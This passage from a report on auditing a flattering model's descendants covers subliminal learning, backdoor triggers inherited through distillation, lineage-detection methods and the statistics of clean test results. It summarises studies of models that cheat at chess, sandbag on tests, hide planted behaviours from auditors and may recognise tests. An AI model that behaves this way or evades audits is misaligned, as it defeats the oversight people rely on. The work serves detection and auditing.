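They then kept the pairs in which the preferred answer's score exceeded the rejected answer's by the most. None of the text was in Spanish, but a student trained on this selection answered in Spanish. This happens because almost every answer correlates slightly, either positively or negatively, with the behavior. One answer has no visible effect, but the effects of thousands that correlate in the same direction add up.

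*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on such a selection strengthens the trait more than training on a random sample, and reports that the effect transfers to different student models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing favorable views of New York City, Catholicism and Stalin between model families through normal-looking text.

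Aden-Ali and colleagues chose the student's training data deliberately, and the teacher wrote none of it. It is unclear how often something similar happens by accident. But companies use models to rank training data for other models, and a ranking is an output, so it would be prudent to count any model whose training data Alder ranked as part of Alder's family.

The behavior can also change form as it passes between models. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that an image generator that used a student model to read its prompts drew the student's favorite animal more often. An auditor who counts only one kind of praise, or tests only chatbots, could miss cases like these.

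### Ten generations

Most of this work follows one teacher and one student, which leaves open whether a hidden trait dies out along a chain.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this by extending the owl experiment to ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen2.5 model on 90 examples that expressed a preference for owls. Each of these teachers produced 30,000 number lists, and a filter kept only those made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, and that copy produced the numbers used to train the next, so only the three teachers were fine-tuned on text containing the word "owl".

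At each generation, the researchers used 20 prompts to ask for a choice of animal, repeating each prompt three times. The teachers named the owl in all 180 answers. Their students named it in 100 of 180 (55.6 percent), and the tenth generation named it in 38 of 180 (21.1 percent). The original model never named it in 300 answers.

Most of the loss came at the first step. The average decay over the early steps implies a rate of roughly 30 percent at generation five, the depth of the Granite family.

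The researchers also measured the trait inside the models. They ran a teacher and the original model on the same prompts, recorded their internal activity at the end of each prompt, and averaged the difference between them. This gave a direction, v, in which the owl training had moved the model. The probe score of a later model is how far it has moved in the same direction:

score = v · (activity in the model − activity in the original)

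To avoid a circular test, they scored each lineage along a direction built from the teachers of the other two. At generation ten, the score in one of the later layers was still about 58 percent of the teacher's, while the students named the owl about a fifth as often as their teachers did.

The two measures separated completely when the researchers changed the system prompt at generation ten:

| System prompt at test | Answers naming the owl in each lineage, out of 60 | Prompts with a positive probe score, out of 20 |
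|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 12, 11 and 15 | 20 in every lineage |
| Empty | 0, 0 and 0 | 20 in every lineage |
| ChatGPT persona | 1, 0 and 2 | 20 in every lineage |

The three teachers still named the owl in 75 to 87 percent of answers when the system prompt was empty, so the question alone could bring out the preference. An auditor whose only tests of the tenth generation had no system prompt would not have found the preference.

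A positive score could still reflect a trace that has no effect on behavior. To check, Vo and colleagues took the difference between a tenth-generation student and the original model and added it to the original model's activity. At the highest strength they reported, the original model named the owl in 18.9 percent of answers with an empty system prompt. The students used to calculate the difference still named it in none of theirs. In this report's terms, the empty prompt had suppressed the students' preference without removing it.

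Halving the dose also removed most of the effect. With Qwen's default prompt, the strongest dose produced owls in 20 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the lineage, while half that dose produced them in 0 to 5 percent. If the same holds for weights, merging an affected model with a clean one could reduce a behavior by much more than half while leaving half of the underlying change in place.

The experiment included two control lineages. In one, the researchers skipped the owl training, and the probe found essentially nothing over two generations. In the other, the teacher wrote so much text instead of numbers that the filter removed nearly all its output, and the trait didn't pass. Yet under the default prompt, that lineage's probe scores were 15 to 18 percent of its teacher's, and adding its student's difference to the original model produced no owls at the same doses. A positive score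 alone therefore doesn't prove that a model has the trait. The probe also requires a teacher known to have the trait, which Alder's developer has but someone looking for an unknown fault would not.

The rates apply only to a narrow setting. The researchers chose two of the study's three lineages because an unusually large share of the teachers' output passed the filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random starting point, that share ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. All three lineages used the same harmless trait, base model and kind of adapter. Ten generations are also too few to show whether the behavior eventually reaches zero or settles at some low level.

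*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied longer chains in which the training text openly showed the trait. The study used seven traits, including sycophancy, and scored each model from 1 to 100. When every generation started again from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded, though some lasted 20 generations with enough data. A trait grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of the 270 trials that trained models on documents, and in those 12 the writing generally became less coherent.

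Traits did grow reliably under one kind of training, in which each generation started from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer the predecessor's answers over the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when the researchers started every generation from the original model's weights instead.

This matters for Alder because Vo and colleagues also restarted from the original model at every generation. In practice, a maker usually continues from the parent's weights, as Alder-Law's did, so the habit doesn't have to pass through data. The decline from 55.6 to 21.1 percent is therefore a poor guide to fine-tuned descendants, which may lose much less of the habit. If a company keeps training a model to prefer its own earlier answers, the auditor should test every version.

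### Triggered behavior in students

Triggers further complicate distillation because the student's training data may never contain them. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with image classifiers. Artificial triggers worked on 96 to nearly 100 percent of images in the teachers, but on less than 1 percent in students trained on clean images. When the trigger was a pattern found in ordinary images, students still showed the behavior about 95 to 99 percent of the time.

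*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence in language models. The teacher models refused any request that contained a certain rare string, and the students were smaller models from the same product families. The string had almost no specific effect on students whose training prompts never contained it.

When 5 percent of the prompts contained the trigger, always at the end, students refused in 95 to 97 percent of triggered cases, nearly as often as their teachers. When the trigger's position varied instead, the rate was 16 percent for Qwen students, 47 percent for Llama and 79 percent for Gemma.

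The researchers then trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers plus the planted refusals. When the trigger string came at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students still refused 87 to 93 percent of the time. They had learned the behavior from the 150 planted refusals, so certifying the teacher would not have protected them. The smallest student, a Qwen model, learned the behavior only when it had a teacher.

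The students' triggers also differed from their teachers'. Gemma teachers that had learned to react to the string at the end of a request also reacted to it in the middle in 44 to 89 percent of cases, while their students did so in only 10 to 14 percent. An auditor who tested the string only in the middle would have thought the students much safer than they were.

Keeping the trigger out of the data may not be enough when teacher and student start with the same weights. Sumit's teachers and students started with different weights. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used the same base model for both and got a different result. They trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, and the teachers did so 95.5 percent of the time. Students then trained only on the teachers' number lists, which contained no names and no French. The students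 answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with those female names and never for prompts with male names.

At each step, the students in that experiment learned from the probabilities the teacher had assigned to possible next numbers as well as the number it chose, which is more information than ordinary text provides. When the researchers trained students on the chosen numbers alone, they needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0 percent before falling to 8.5 percent. A company distilling its own model can easily supply the probabilities, but an outsider copying answers from a chatbot usually can't get them all.

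Dubiński and colleagues also used numbers alone to pass on a tendency to cheat at a computer chess game. Students cheated in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for students of ordinary teachers. In another test with a different base model, training on a teacher's unrelated answers did not pass on the teacher's skill at counting letters.

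Flattery is more like the natural patterns in Lee's images than like a rare string. People often show chatbots their business plans, essays and poems, so an ordinary training set probably contains prompts that invite it. The auditor should therefore expect students trained on Alder's everyday answers to inherit the habit more often than the experiments with rare triggers suggest.

### The routes compared

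The rates below come from behaviors that researchers planted and could easily recognize. They are useful for deciding where to look first, but they don't give the probability that a particular model flatters.

| Route | What carries the behavior | Typical survival | What reduces or stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on other data | The parent's weights | 0 to 100 percent of the original rate, depending on how the researchers planted it (Cui and colleagues) | Clean examples of the affected task sometimes help; safety training is unreliable |
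| Merging | Changes to the weights, especially those that both parents share | A shared change stays whole in a simple average; one parent's change is halved | Merging with models that never had the behavior, though only partly |
| Distillation on text that shows the behavior | The teacher's answers and any bad examples in the data | 16 to 97 percent of triggered prompts (Sumit and colleagues) | Keeping the trigger and bad examples out, if teacher and student have different base models |
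| Distillation on unrelated text, same base model | Faint statistical patterns | 55.6 percent after one step and 21.1 percent after ten (Vo and colleagues); 23.5 percent for a triggered behavior (Dubiński and colleagues) | Usually a different base model; a penalty on drifting during training |
| Ordinary text that a model helped select | Many weak correlations that add up | Crosses model families, with no typical rate | Keeping affected models out of data selection |
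| Repeated training on a predecessor's answers | The answers, plus the weights if training continues from them | Usually steady or fading, but can grow when each round continues from the last (Roe and colleagues) | Restarting from the original model, which mostly prevents growth |

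## Finding every model in the family

An auditor who knows how flattery spreads can decide which kinds of relatives to test first, but still needs a list of them. The auditor can start with Hugging Face, where a model's page has a field for its base model. A program can collect every model whose page lists Alder as its base, then every model whose page lists one of those, and so on until it finds no new ones.

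Most makers leave the parentage field empty. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found parentage data for only 25.8 percent. Few of the rest can be starting models, because by its count 99.6 percent of the library's models are fine-tuned from something else. The data was missing for 54.3 percent of even the most-downloaded fifth, and for more than 88 percent of models below the 40th percentile for downloads. A completed field can also be wrong, since makers often copy these details from another repository or edit them by hand.

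### Other records

The text of a model's page sometimes names the parent when the field doesn't. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a test of this on 2,055 recorded parent-child pairs. With the field removed, a program that only pulled model names out of the remaining text found the right parent in 54.3 percent of cases. The rate is probably lower for models whose makers never filled in the field, since every model in the test had a known parent. Many models have no page text at all. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* puts the share above half, while Laufer and colleagues found it to be a third, perhaps because the two treat nearly empty pages differently.

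License notices are an unreliable way to find a model's descendants. Common open licenses require anyone who redistributes a model to keep the original copyright notice, but few people do. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that only 5.75 percent of applications kept the notice of a model they used, even when the model came with a complete one. License labels are no more reliable. In Laufer's data, parent and child had different licenses in 15 percent of 320,065 recorded relationships, often because the child had a looser one. If Alder's family were typical, a search for its license would miss about one in seven of its direct children.

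Training-data records are the only public documents likely to reveal a distilled model such as Sprig. Jewitt's team could link only 26 percent of models (39,942 of 152,246) to a named dataset, even counting datasets listed for a model's ancestors. A dataset's name also may not reveal which model wrote its answers.

Download records show that somebody copied a file, but not what they did with it, and automated systems inflate the counts (Hugging Face, 2026). A maker's own training logs are much better, since they can cover unpublished models and include the source of each training example. The auditor can get these logs only if the maker kept them and agrees to share them.

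### The size and shape of families

The size of a family depends heavily on the counting rule. In its March 2026 report, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen". A similarly loose rule might explain why Alibaba's own August count was about twice Hugging Face's.

The date attached to a count can also be wrong. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives the same 113,000 figure for mid-2025. That figure was unlikely to still be right in March 2026, because the family was growing by about 200 models a day.

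According to the August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Google's models had 82,506 derivatives and Qwen had 4.7 times as many as Meta's Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. These totals combine the derivatives of many starting models. Alibaba told Fortune that it had released more than 460 Qwen models, and Laufer and colleagues treat even two sizes of the same Qwen release as separate families. A certificate for one family would cover only a small part of Qwen's total.

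Most families are broad and fairly shallow. In the *Atlas* data, 79 percent of models were childless and had at least one childless sibling, but some lines of descent were nearly 40 generations long. Laufer and colleagues report that fine-tuned models are far more likely to have descendants than quantized models or adapters. An auditor should therefore worry more about missing a fine-tuned model than a quantized one, because missing a fine-tuned model may also mean missing its descendants.

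### Comparing weights

When the records are silent, the files themselves may still show where a model came from. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that each layer of a network contains thousands of small computing units whose order is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. Two models that started from different random weights will have unrelated orders, whereas a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order. Applied to Alder and a suspected descendant, their test works like this:

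1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each of Alder's units with a similar unit in the other model, choosing the best one-to-one matching overall.
3. Measure how closely the positions of the paired units agree.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of agreement at least this strong if the models had independent starting points.
5. Repeat for the other layers and combine the p-values.

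The researchers tried this test on 21 models with the same layout as the 7-billion-weight Llama, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), equal to 37.5 percent of Llama 2's original training. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test correctly found no relationship.

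An auditor searching a whole library of models needs a very strict p-value threshold, because the usual cutoff of 0.05 would produce about 137,000 false matches among 2.75 million unrelated models. Related pairs typically gave p-values too small for a computer's standard number format, so a strict threshold should miss few of them.

Someone trying to hide a model's origin could shuffle its units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test. It matches the units of two models twice, using two sets of internal signals that any shuffle should rearrange in the same way, and then checks whether the two matchings agree. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but in their experiments it separated related from unrelated models, even after they retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works between models of different sizes, and they used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone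 into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

Both tests detect any shared ancestry, so they would also pick out models that came from the same base model but branched off before Alder learned to flatter. To separate these from Alder's descendants, the auditor could check whether a model's weights are closer to Alder's or to the base model's.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) uses such distances to reconstruct whole family trees. Its method first groups models whose weights are close together, then links near neighbors within each group. It identifies the parent in each linked pair by counting extreme weights, which tend to become rarer during fine-tuning. For LoRA adapters, it measures the complexity, or rank, of the difference between two models' weights. If one model adds an adapter of width 8 to the other, the difference has a rank of at most 8, while the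 difference between two siblings with such adapters can have a rank of up to 16.

The researchers tested the method on image models. In four collections of 105 models each, it recovered 83 to 100 percent of the parent-child links with the right direction. On a deeper tree of 121 models, accuracy was 79 percent. Quantizing half of the models reduced accuracy by less than one point. The method also sorted the four collections into families without error, which matters more to a certifier, although the researchers told it how many families to look for.

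The amount of data may be a bigger obstacle than the error rate. Lan's team took a random sample of 2,890 models, which filled 40 terabytes. At the same average size, all 2.75 million models would fill about 38 petabytes. The auditor can skip models whose layout rules out inheriting Alder's weights, and could use compact fingerprints like those in *TensorDex* to choose which of the others to compare in full. But Lan's team designed their fingerprints to save storage space, so someone would need to measure how many real descendants they miss when used this way.

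### Comparing answers

Many companies let people use a model without giving them its weights, so the auditor has to rely on its answers. Directly comparing two models' answers is an unreliable way to tell whether they are related. In Zhu's experiments, the predictions of a programming model derived from Llama 2 differed more from Llama 2's than did the predictions of two models that shared no weights with Llama 2.

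Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, get around this by using unrelated models as controls. They send random text fragments to the suspected descendant, the possible parent and the controls, avoiding fragments such as "To be or not to" that almost any model would continue the same way. For each fragment they record only the next token. They then calculate

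agreement = fragments on which two models chose the same token / all fragments

A suspect model counts as a descendant if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control. The test also corrects for the number of comparisons, since more controls mean more chances of a lucky result.

With 3,000 fragments per model, the test found 80 to 90 percent of real parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95 percent of the pairs it reported were real. Choosing the fragments more carefully reduced the number needed to about 500. When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as Alder's auditor would, nearly all the reported matches were correct, but the test missed about as many descendants as before. If 400 descendants had no parentage data, the auditor should expect to miss 40 to 80 of them.

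Asking more questions doesn't solve this. The test then detects weaker relationships, but it also starts to report models that are alike for other reasons, such as similar training data. Poor controls are a bigger problem. In the more varied of the two collections, using only four randomly chosen controls reduced the share of correct matches to below 10 percent.

A developer who shuffled the training data randomly and recorded the order can also use that order to look for a model's descendants. Language models tend to remember text better if it appeared later in training, so a descendant's memory may reflect the order in which the original model was trained on its data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test of this on more than 40 fine-tuned models. In all but six, the match with the parent's training order had a p-value of about one in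 100 million or less.

### Merged models and distilled students

Merging complicates the family tree more than it complicates the list of members. Averaging Alder-Law and Alder-Med leaves their units in the same order, so Zhu's first test should still connect Alder-Blend to Alder. Zhu's second test can also find individual parts copied from another model. It detected shared weights between Mistral-7B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model with a different design, only some of whose layers came from Mistral.

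Identifying both parents of a merged model is harder. The method of Horwitz and colleagues assumes one parent per model, and they tried identifying two only in a preliminary experiment. Some studies drop the extra parents. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), for instance, keeps only the most-downloaded parent of each merged model to avoid counting the model twice. That is reasonable for the study's purpose, but if somebody merged Alder-Law with a model that is downloaded more often, the merged model would be left out of Alder's family.

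Distilled students are a much bigger problem. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a student as independent of its teacher if it starts from its own random weights. A student that starts from Alder's base model does show up in weight comparisons, but only as a cousin of Alder, whether or not it learned from Alder. The auditor should test these cousins for flattery anyway, because hidden signals in training data pass most easily between models with the same base. Comparing answers could reveal some students, but Nikolić's benchmarks consisted of models adapted in ordinary ways, so the success rate on them may not apply to distilled students.

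A watermark is a better signal for the auditor to look for. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine which possible next tokens are "green", and the model slightly favors green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a detectable trace of the same preference.

The auditor looks for the trace by feeding marked text to the student and recording its most likely next token at each point. *TextSeal* (2026), which tested a newer watermark, counts each short run of preceding tokens only once, so repeated phrases don't count as new evidence. Suppose that half of all tokens are green and the auditor checks 10,000 different contexts. If the student wasn't trained on marked text, about 5,000 of its predicted tokens should be green, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 would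 be four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

The watermark in *TextSeal* did not significantly change how much student models learned from their teacher's solutions to math problems, so a developer might be willing to use one. But the developer has to add it before anyone collects the teacher's answers. If the original Alder had no watermark, adding one to Alder-Fixed won't help identify Sprig, and *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* reports that unmarked training text is hard to detect in realistic conditions.

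The trace can also be too weak to find. According to *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), the trace's strength depends on factors including the share of marked text in the training data, the size of the student and the fine-tuning method. The most sensitive version of the test needs the student's weights and the text it trained on. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model never learned from Alder. If Alder only ranked the training data and wrote none of it, there is no watermark to find.

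### Models the auditor can't see

The *Atlas* paper says that companies and laboratories hold many more models privately than the public libraries contain. It gives no estimate, and nobody outside those organizations can count them. Asking the organizations for inventories, as polio campaigns ask laboratories about stored virus, would at least find the models whose owners cooperate. Alder's definition limits the claim to named public repositories and the company's own services, so the certificate wouldn't cover anyone else's private models.

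Models that outsiders can only question are easier to check. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test for a developer who has full access to the original model but can only read the suspect model's answers. The developer uses the original's next-token probabilities to design revealing questions. The test assumes that the suspect's provider doesn't know which questions are coming, so the auditor should keep them secret and send them from an ordinary customer account.

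Deleted pages can leave gaps in a family tree. The lineage study that kept one parent per merged model also discarded any link whose parent or child was no longer in its collection. Under that rule, if Alder-Law's page were taken down, the recorded link between Alder-Law and Alder-Blend would disappear even though Alder-Blend's weights hadn't changed. An auditor can reduce this problem by saving dated copies of the library's records and storing a hash of every model file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so an exact copy has the same hash even if somebody uploads it under another name. A copy with even one changed weight has a different hash, so the auditor has to compare the weights themselves to match it to the original.

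### Estimating how many are missing

Even a careful search may miss some models. An auditor can estimate how many by running two searches, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that one search finds 400 of Alder's descendants, another finds 300, and 240 are on both lists. The second search found 240 of the first search's 400 models, or 60 percent. If it was equally good at finding the rest of the family, then its 300 models are 60 percent of the total:

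estimated total = 400 × 300 / 240 = 500

The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different models, so about 40 of the estimated 500 are missing. A standard formula for the sampling error gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 482 to 518 for the total.

That interval is far too narrow if the searches share a blind spot. Suppose the family has 800 members, 500 with informative pages and 300 with blank ones. Both searches rely on the pages, so neither can find the 300. Among the other 500, the first search finds 80 percent and the second independently finds 60 percent. They return 400 and 300 models with 240 in common, as before, and the auditor again estimates 500.

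Had the searches been independent across all 800 models, they would have shared only about 400 × 300 / 800 = 150. The extra overlap made the family look smaller. More generally, let p and q be a model's chances of appearing in the first and second search, and let p̄ and q̄ be their averages over the family. If chance affects the two searches separately for each model, then for a large family

estimated total ≈ true total / (1 + cov(p, q) / (p̄ q̄))

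where cov(p, q) is the covariance, which is positive if models that are easy for one search to find tend to be easy for the other. In the example it is 0.1125, while p̄ is 0.5 and q̄ is 0.375. The denominator is 1.6, and 800 / 1.6 = 500.

Positive covariance is likely, because popular models have better pages, more downloads and more mentions elsewhere. Wrongly including models that aren't descendants can push the estimate up. If 20 of the first search's 400 models weren't really Alder's descendants and the second search found none of them, the corrected estimate would be 380 × 300 / 240 = 475.

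The best remedy is to make one of the searches random. The auditor could use page records for the first search. In the second, the auditor would draw models at random and compare their weights with Alder's, ignoring their pages. Sampling the entire library would be wasteful, since a family of 500 makes up only about one in 5,500 of its models and a sample of 10,000 would probably catch about two. Drawing only from models with a compatible layout would catch far more. The estimate would still cover only public models that inherited Alder's weights, so distilled students need a separate search.

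### What to publish about coverage

A certifier should publish enough detail for someone else to repeat the search and look for missing models, since every omission weakens the conclusion about the whole family. For Alder, the coverage statement might look like this, using the numbers from the first example:

| Item | Entry for Alder |
|---|---|
| Scope of the search | The libraries and company services searched, and the date of the last search |
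| Models found | 460, each with its file hash, known parents and the evidence linking it to Alder |
| Overlap | 400 from page records, 300 from comparing the weights of randomly drawn models, 240 from both |
| Estimated total | 500 public models that inherited Alder's weights (95% interval 482 to 518), or more if the searches shared blind spots |
| Missed relatives | The share of known descendants that each method failed to find, listed separately for fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled models |
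| False matches | The share of known unrelated models that each method wrongly linked to Alder |
| Unavailable models | Known descendants that the auditor could no longer download, and any surviving copies |
| Outside the estimate | Distilled students, models whose training data Alder ranked, and other organizations' private models |

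## Testing one model, and measuring what the test misses

With 460 models on the list, the auditor can start testing. Many will test clean, and the auditor then has to work out how much evidence each clean result provides that the behavior is absent.

Ordinary flattery has a background rate, so Alder's definition compares two percentages. But some kinds of flattery should almost never happen, such as Alder-Med endorsing a nurse's proposal to give ten times the correct dose. The auditor sends Alder-Med 300 messages with proposals of this kind, and it endorses none of them.

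### What zero out of 300 means

Let p be the rate at which the model endorses such doses. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no endorsements in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. At 95 percent confidence, the highest rate compatible with a clean result is the one that would give a clean result only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

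p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Alder-Med, it puts the rate below about 1 percent, which could still be far too high for a model that advises thousands of nurses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that excluding a rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 clean prompts, 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Excluding 1 in 10,000 for all 460 models would take almost 14 million prompts.

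Public test sets are much smaller. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520.

The rule also assumes that every prompt is a fresh test. People often write a few templates and vary the details, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others. Suppose that each template produces m prompts, and that the answers within a template have correlation ρ. If a single answer has variance σ², the average of m answers has variance

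σ²/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

because each answer varies together with the m − 1 others. The part in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of prompts by it gives a rough count of how many independent prompts they are worth. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The auditor's 300 prompts would then be worth about 88, and the upper limit on the rate would rise from 1 percent to 3.4 percent. Kaur recommends this only as an approximation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a way to calculate the adjustment from the answers themselves.

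Repeating a prompt causes the same problem. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as about 407 independent ones. Unlimited repeats of the same prompts would have raised that number to only about 465 (120/0.258).

A few repeats are still useful, because a model can answer the same prompt safely one time and badly the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeated prompts 100 times and found failures that smaller samples missed. About 5.5 percent of answers failed even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output most predictable.

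In the owl experiment, Vo and colleagues got no owls in 300 answers from the original model. With a formula slightly more cautious than the rule of three, the upper limit on its owl rate is 1.3 percent. But they used only 20 prompts, with 15 answers to each. If all the answers to a prompt always agreed, the 300 answers would count as only 20 independent ones, and the limit would be 14 percent. The right limit is probably between the two.

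### Conditions, triggers and models that recognize a test

A clean result puts an upper limit on the behavior's rate only for the kind of prompt the auditor sampled. If a model flatters only in Portuguese, a test in English will miss it no matter how long it runs. Kaur compared two popular test sets, including AdvBench, with 9,089 messages from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages.

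Researchers have built models that show how narrow the conditions for a behavior can be. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. Another becomes peppier as a conversation goes on, so a test that asks only single questions would miss most of the change. The system prompt can matter just as much, and the tenth-generation owl students never named the owl when the system prompt was empty. Rounding the weights can also revive a suppressed behavior, so the auditor should test the compressed file that people run as well as the original.

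Five languages, three system prompts, short and long conversations, with and without tools, and two levels of weight precision make 120 combinations of these conditions. Testing each with 300 prompts would take 36,000 prompts per model. The auditor could instead spread 3,000 prompts evenly across the combinations and, after a clean result, conclude that the average rate is at most about 0.1 percent. But each combination would get only 25 prompts, so the rate in any one of them could still be as high as 11 percent. It makes sense to concentrate on the combinations that people use most and those where the original Alder flattered, and to list the others as untested.

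Random prompts are unlikely to find a rare trigger. If a trigger phrase appears in one message in a million, 30,000 random messages have only a 3 percent chance of including it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of a model's internals that needs no information about the trigger. However, the test couldn't cleanly separate a hidden tendency to cheat on graded tasks from the effects of ordinary training on such tasks.

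Test prompts are also less informative if the model recognizes them. If it recognizes nine out of ten and behaves well on those, 3,000 prompts are only as informative as 300 that it doesn't recognize. If it recognizes all of them, sending more won't help. Using real users' messages, with their permission, should make a test harder to recognize. Test recognition is probably a smaller problem for flattery, which nobody trained Alder to hide, than for a behavior that someone deliberately concealed.

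### Measuring the misses

Few of the misses in a test for ordinary flattery are due to chance. Suppose a control model flatters 10 percent of the time and the tested model 18 percent. With 1,000 independent messages for each model, the auditor would wrongly clear the tested model only about once in 10,000 tests. The bigger risk is that the auditor chooses the wrong contexts or the grader overlooks flattery, and no formula gives the size of that risk.

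The auditor can measure it with positive controls, which are models known to have the behavior. Polio programs do something similar when they check that clinics report paralysis from other causes. The share of positive controls that a test finds is its sensitivity. The auditor also needs to know how often the test flags clean models, because the value of a clean result depends on both:

odds that the model is affected, after a clean result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

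Kaur gives the example of a test that flags 90 percent of affected models and 10 percent of clean ones. If this test doesn't flag a model, the odds that the model is affected fall to about a ninth of what they were. If the test also flagged 85 percent of clean models, the odds would fall only to two-thirds of what they were. Kaur adds that AI laboratories routinely build suitable controls but almost never report how many of them their tests find.

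The original Alder and any descendants already known to flatter are obvious controls. However, people noticed the flattery in those models, so it may be easier to detect there than in models still in circulation. The auditor should therefore introduce flattery into clean models by the routes it could have spread through, including fine-tuning, merging and distillation.

The controls should also vary in strength. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a convenient way to do this by averaging a trained model with the original:

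new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one of their models, a planted medical bias stayed at about full strength when q was 0.8 but fell below their minimum when q was 0.6. An auditor could turn one control into a series by using several values of q.

Someone then has to check that each control has the behavior, because a control that lacks it makes the test look less sensitive than it is. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the models released with AuditBench, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly exceed the original model's rate.

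The clean models need further training too, or testers could pick out the others by looking for signs of recent fine-tuning. *CleanScore* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when it planted test questions in a model's training data. Fine-tuning changed the model's scores on all questions, so the researchers compared 100 planted questions with 100 they had kept out. For Alder, a colleague could train half the models on flattering answers and half on honest answers to the same messages, then give them all to the testers without labels.

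### What blind audits have found

Several groups have run experiments like this. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The result is encouraging, but one model is too few to estimate a detection rate.

*AuditBench* has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, which include flattery and deference to users who are wrong. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses per investigation. It found the behavior in 35.5 percent of investigations with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool, though a stronger investigator might do better.

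The averages don't show how much results differed between behaviors. Ordinary chat reliably revealed flattery, but it revealed deference in only 17 of 64 investigations. Giving the investigator a set of earlier test conversations raised that to 41. Every model in the benchmark has an unwanted behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

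In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested an AI auditor on eight harmful models and five clean ones, auditing each model 20 times. With all its tools, the auditor caught the harmful models in 56.2 percent of audits at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, or one false alarm in 100 audits of clean models. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the detection rate fell to 6.2 percent, so the 56.2 percent figure depends heavily on one or two audits.

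The auditor in that study could also read the fine-tuning data. When it could only question the models, it caught 1.4 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Few of Alder's descendants come with their training data, so the auditor of a public family will often have less evidence than the auditor in the study had.

False alarms were the main problem in an auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which deliberately performed below their ability on some tests. After up to 160 person-hours, the team had caught one of the two and wrongly flagged all three clean models, some of which had odd but harmless habits. Further work, which included training the models, raised the number of correct verdicts from one to two. The researchers warn that five models are too few to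 give a reliable detection rate.

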